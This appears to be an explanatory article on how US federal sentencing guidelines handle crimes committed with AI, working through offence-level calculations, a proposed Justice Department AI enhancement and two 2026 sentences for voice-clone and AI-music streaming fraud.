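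At Oxford, Monaco also cited an argument against writing special rules for new technology. The judge Frank Easterbrook said in 1996 that the internet no more needed its own body of law than horses needed a "Law of the Horse", because ordinary law already dealt with people who sold horses, raced them or got kicked by them. "Identity theft using AI is still identity theft," Monaco said. She was not proposing new crimes, but she left open whether the sentencing rules would eventually have to mention AI.

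### How offence levels become months

The Federal Sentencing Guidelines give each type of crime a base offence level. Other rules add levels for factors such as the amount stolen, or subtract them, most often for a guilty plea. The judge then uses a table to find the sentencing range for the total offence level and the defendant's criminal record. At level 28, the range for someone with little or no record is 78 to 97 months.

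Two more levels raise a sentencing range like that by about a quarter, which adds a few months for a small fraud and around two years for a very large one.

The range has been advisory since a 2005 Supreme Court decision. Judges must also consider the seriousness of the crime and the need to deter others and protect the public, and they can go above or below the range. A judge who thinks AI made a fraud worse can therefore impose a longer sentence without a rule about AI.

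No rule did name it when Monaco spoke. VonCannon, a defence lawyer and former federal prosecutor, identified two existing rules that might apply, each worth two levels:

- **Sophisticated means** (§2B1.1(b)(10)(C)) belongs to the guideline for fraud and theft. It covers especially complex or intricate ways of committing or hiding the crime. If the total is still below 12, the rule raises it to 12.
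- **Special skill** (§3B1.3) can apply to other types of crime too. The defendant must have used an ability that the general public lacks, usually one that takes substantial training. VonCannon's examples were an AI programmer and someone with a doctorate in computer science.

### A $25 million deepfake fraud

VonCannon applied these rules to the Hong Kong video call, supposing that an American court had convicted its ringleader of wire fraud, which is fraud carried out by electronic communication. VonCannon started from a base level of 6 and added 22 for a loss of more than $25 million. The resulting level of 28 gives a range of 78 to 97 months. An increase for sophisticated means raised the range to 97 to 121 months. If the ringleader had used computer science training to make the videos, a further increase for special skill would raise it to 121 to 151 months.

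The base offense level should probably be 7. The fraud guideline sets that level for convictions with a maximum sentence of 20 years or more, and wire fraud carries a maximum of 20 years.

The loss table has changed as well. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised its dollar thresholds for inflation from 1 November 2026. A loss of $25.6 million, the amount stolen in Hong Kong, now adds 20 levels instead of 22. With both corrections, and the same two levels for each of the AI-related increases, the ranges in months are:

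| Increases applied | VonCannon's calculation | Base level 7, old loss table | Base level 7, new loss table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78–97 | 87–108 | 70–87 |
| Sophisticated means | 97–121 | 108–135 | 87–108 |
| Sophisticated means and special skill | 121–151 | 135–168 | 108–135 |

These figures leave out any reduction for a guilty plea, which usually takes off three levels.

VonCannon's main point still holds after the corrections. The two increases together would still add 38 to 48 months, compared with 43 to 54 in the original example. But the inflation adjustment has removed as many levels as the increase for sophisticated means adds. A ringleader who receives that increase under the new table faces 87 to 108 months, the same range a ringleader without the increase faced under the old table.

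The Commission changed the loss table because of inflation, not AI. It calculated that a dollar in 2014 was worth $1.36 in 2025, so a loss that crossed one of the old thresholds represented less harm than it once had. Not every defendant benefits from the change, since a $20 million loss adds 20 levels under either table.

### When AI makes the crime easy

Both rules depend on a crime being difficult in some way, but criminals use AI largely to make crimes easier. Someone who clones a voice with a commercial service may only need to upload a recording and type the words, which takes no special skill.

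Whether it counts as sophisticated is more arguable. A prosecutor could point to how convincing the result was. The defence could reply that the rule is about how complex the defendant's conduct was, and that this part took a few minutes. The Hong Kong scheme would probably qualify anyway, because the fraudsters staged a meeting, backed it up through several other channels and spread the money over five bank accounts. The increase would then reflect their planning at least as much as their use of AI. A novice who makes one call to a grandparent in a grandchild's cloned voice might get no increase.

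Monaco's policy has a weakness if Cynthia Kaiser was right that novices gain the most from AI, because the existing rules are least likely to apply to them. VonCannon expected lawyers to argue case by case over how closely AI had to be connected with the crime before a prosecutor could ask for a longer sentence.

### The request for an AI enhancement

On 15 July 2024, two months after the San Francisco warning, the Criminal Division of the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) acted on Monaco's second promise. In its annual letter to the Sentencing Commission, it recommended that the Commission consider an enhancement for any defendant who used AI to prepare or commit an offence or to try to avoid arrest. The new rule would go in Chapter Three of the guidelines, whose adjustments apply across different types of crime. The Division did not propose how many levels the enhancement should add.

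It argued that AI can make crimes easier to commit, increase the harm they do and help offenders delay or escape detection. It singled out cybercrime and elections as particular concerns because the damage can go well beyond individual victims. It also said that the enhancement, unlike the two existing rules, would apply to every type of crime and to any use of AI, however simple, including cloning a voice with little effort.

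But the enhancement would also have reached much further than Monaco had proposed in Oxford, because it no longer required that AI make the offence significantly more dangerous. As the Division described it, the enhancement could cover a robber who used a chatbot to check a bank's opening hours. As companies build AI into telephones, search engines and word processors, a growing share of planned crimes will involve it. If the increase applied to nearly everyone, it would lengthen sentences without distinguishing worse crimes from lesser ones.

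The obvious fix is to restore Monaco's condition, for example by requiring that AI substantially increased the harm or helped the offender avoid detection. But the U.S. Department of Justice had some reason to be wary of narrow wording. In the same letter, it complained about a recent two-level increase for people who sell fake pills containing fentanyl. That increase requires the seller to have represented or marketed the pills as genuine, and dealers tend to rely on the pills' appearance instead of making any claim about them. Courts applied the increase to one defendant in its first two months.

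Still, prosecutors could more easily prove that a narrower AI rule applied. They already have to show how a fraud defendant deceived the victim, so the judge would often see the evidence about a cloned voice anyway.

Double counting is another difficulty. If AI enables a fraudster to deceive more people, the losses grow, and the loss table already adds levels for that. The enhancement for sophisticated means might add two more, so a separate AI enhancement could punish the same advantage three times. In explaining how its proposal differed from the existing rules, the Department showed that the proposal would reach additional cases, but not why several increases should apply in the same case.

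The Commission could prevent some of this by telling judges not to combine increases. It had done so for body armor. A judge who applied the increase for a violent felon who wore body armor during another crime could not also apply the general body armor increase. Money lost is also a poor measure of some harms that worried the Department, such as misleading voters with a clone of a candidate's voice. For those crimes, an AI enhancement would account for harm that the loss table does not measure.

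The Department also wanted to send "a valuable early signal" that people who exploit AI would face higher penalties. This was probably its weakest argument. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, and many online fraudsters work from countries where American agents cannot easily arrest them. A trafficked worker in a Southeast Asian scam compound can hardly respond to a change in American guidelines. The Department's argument about just punishment is stronger because it does not depend on criminals knowing the rules.

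A separate enhancement would also produce a count of the cases in which a court found that the defendant used AI, though the Department did not make this argument. The Commission records how often courts apply each increase, which is how the Department could tell that the fake-pill rule was hardly being used. A similar count for AI would be much better evidence than IC3's label for complaints that mention AI. The existing increase for sophisticated means cannot supply that count, because it covers shell companies and offshore accounts as well as deepfakes. But courts could record the use of AI without adding any prison time for it.

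### What the Commission changed

The amendments that took effect in November 2025 did not include the AI enhancement. By then Monaco had left office with the Biden administration, and the Department had moved the Oxford speech to an archive of material that it warns may be outdated. Archiving a speech does not repeal the policy it describes, so the move is weak evidence that prosecutors had abandoned the policy.

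In April 2026, the U.S. Sentencing Commission adopted two changes that help show where an AI rule might fit. The first was the new loss table. For the second, the Commission examined 298 rules for particular types of crime and deleted 26 that courts had not applied in five years.

One of the deleted rules dealt with large "dial-a-porn" businesses, which sold obscene recordings by telephone. Rules written for a particular technology can outlive it, but an AI enhancement would be more likely to end up applying to almost any crime as the technology spread. The clean-up did not remove the sophisticated means enhancement, and neither the clean-up nor the new loss table mentions AI.

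### Two sentences from 2026

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the use of AI lengthened a particular sentence. The probation officer's report, which calculates the guideline range, and the judge's written statement of reasons are normally confidential. Prosecutors' sentencing arguments and hearing transcripts are more often public. A press release about a sentence may emphasize the use of AI without showing that it added any time.

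David Sanchez's case resembles what the San Francisco office described. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), Sanchez persuaded the organizers of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose appeal comes mainly from jokes and celebrity, that the popular online streamer N3ON had agreed to promote it. He set up accounts that seemed to belong to N3ON, posed as the streamer and his representative, and signed agreements in the streamer's name. He also sent an AI-generated recording in N3ON's voice to confirm the deal. The victims transferred about $260,000 in cryptocurrency.

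Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, and on 24 November 2026 the Department announced a sentence of 47 months. Aggravated identity theft carries a mandatory two years, which the judge must add to the sentence for the other crime, leaving 23 months for the money laundering.

The two years are for using a real person's identity, with or without AI. The false accounts and signed agreements could have supported the charge even if Sanchez had never sent the recording. About half of the sentence comes from a law that does not mention AI, which fits Monaco's remark that identity theft using AI is still identity theft.

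It also adds far more than the guideline rules would in a fraud of this size. Under the new loss table, a wire fraud of $260,000 comes to level 17, or 24 to 30 months for someone with little or no record. Using sophisticated means would raise that range by six or seven months, to 30 to 37 months. The calculation for Sanchez would have been different because he was convicted of money laundering. The Department's account of the case does not establish that any of his 23 months was for using AI.

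From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith uploaded music he had made with AI to streaming services and had automated accounts play it, which brought in royalties that should have gone to other musicians. Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to give back $8 million. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026.

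AI gave Smith plenty of tracks to upload, but his crime was automating the plays, not uploading the tracks. heise online's *AI streaming fraud* describes how he ran the automated plays from rented cloud computers and paid for accounts with company debit cards obtained under false names. The U.S. Department of Justice indictment quotes one platform's ban on using bots or scripts to raise play counts. Smith could have committed the same fraud with music made by people, though probably at greater expense.

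The prosecutors had asked for a sentence closer to four years, and the defence for no prison. Judge John Koeltl called the fraud "extremely serious" and stressed how long it had lasted. Cooke reports no comment from the judge on AI. The US attorney, Jamie McDonald, did emphasize AI, saying in the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) that Smith had "exploited super intelligence technology". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

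Even the length of the sentence prosecutors requested does not show whether they wanted an increase for AI. Smith faced a maximum of five years after his plea, according to heise online, so his base level would have been 6. A loss of $8 million added 18 levels under the table in force that October, and a guilty plea normally takes off three. The result is level 21, or 37 to 46 months. A two-level increase for sophisticated means would raise it to level 23, or 46 to 57 months. Prosecutors asked for nearly four years, which is close to the 46 months where the two ranges meet, and other adjustments could have moved the total either way. Smith received less than half the minimum of the lower range.
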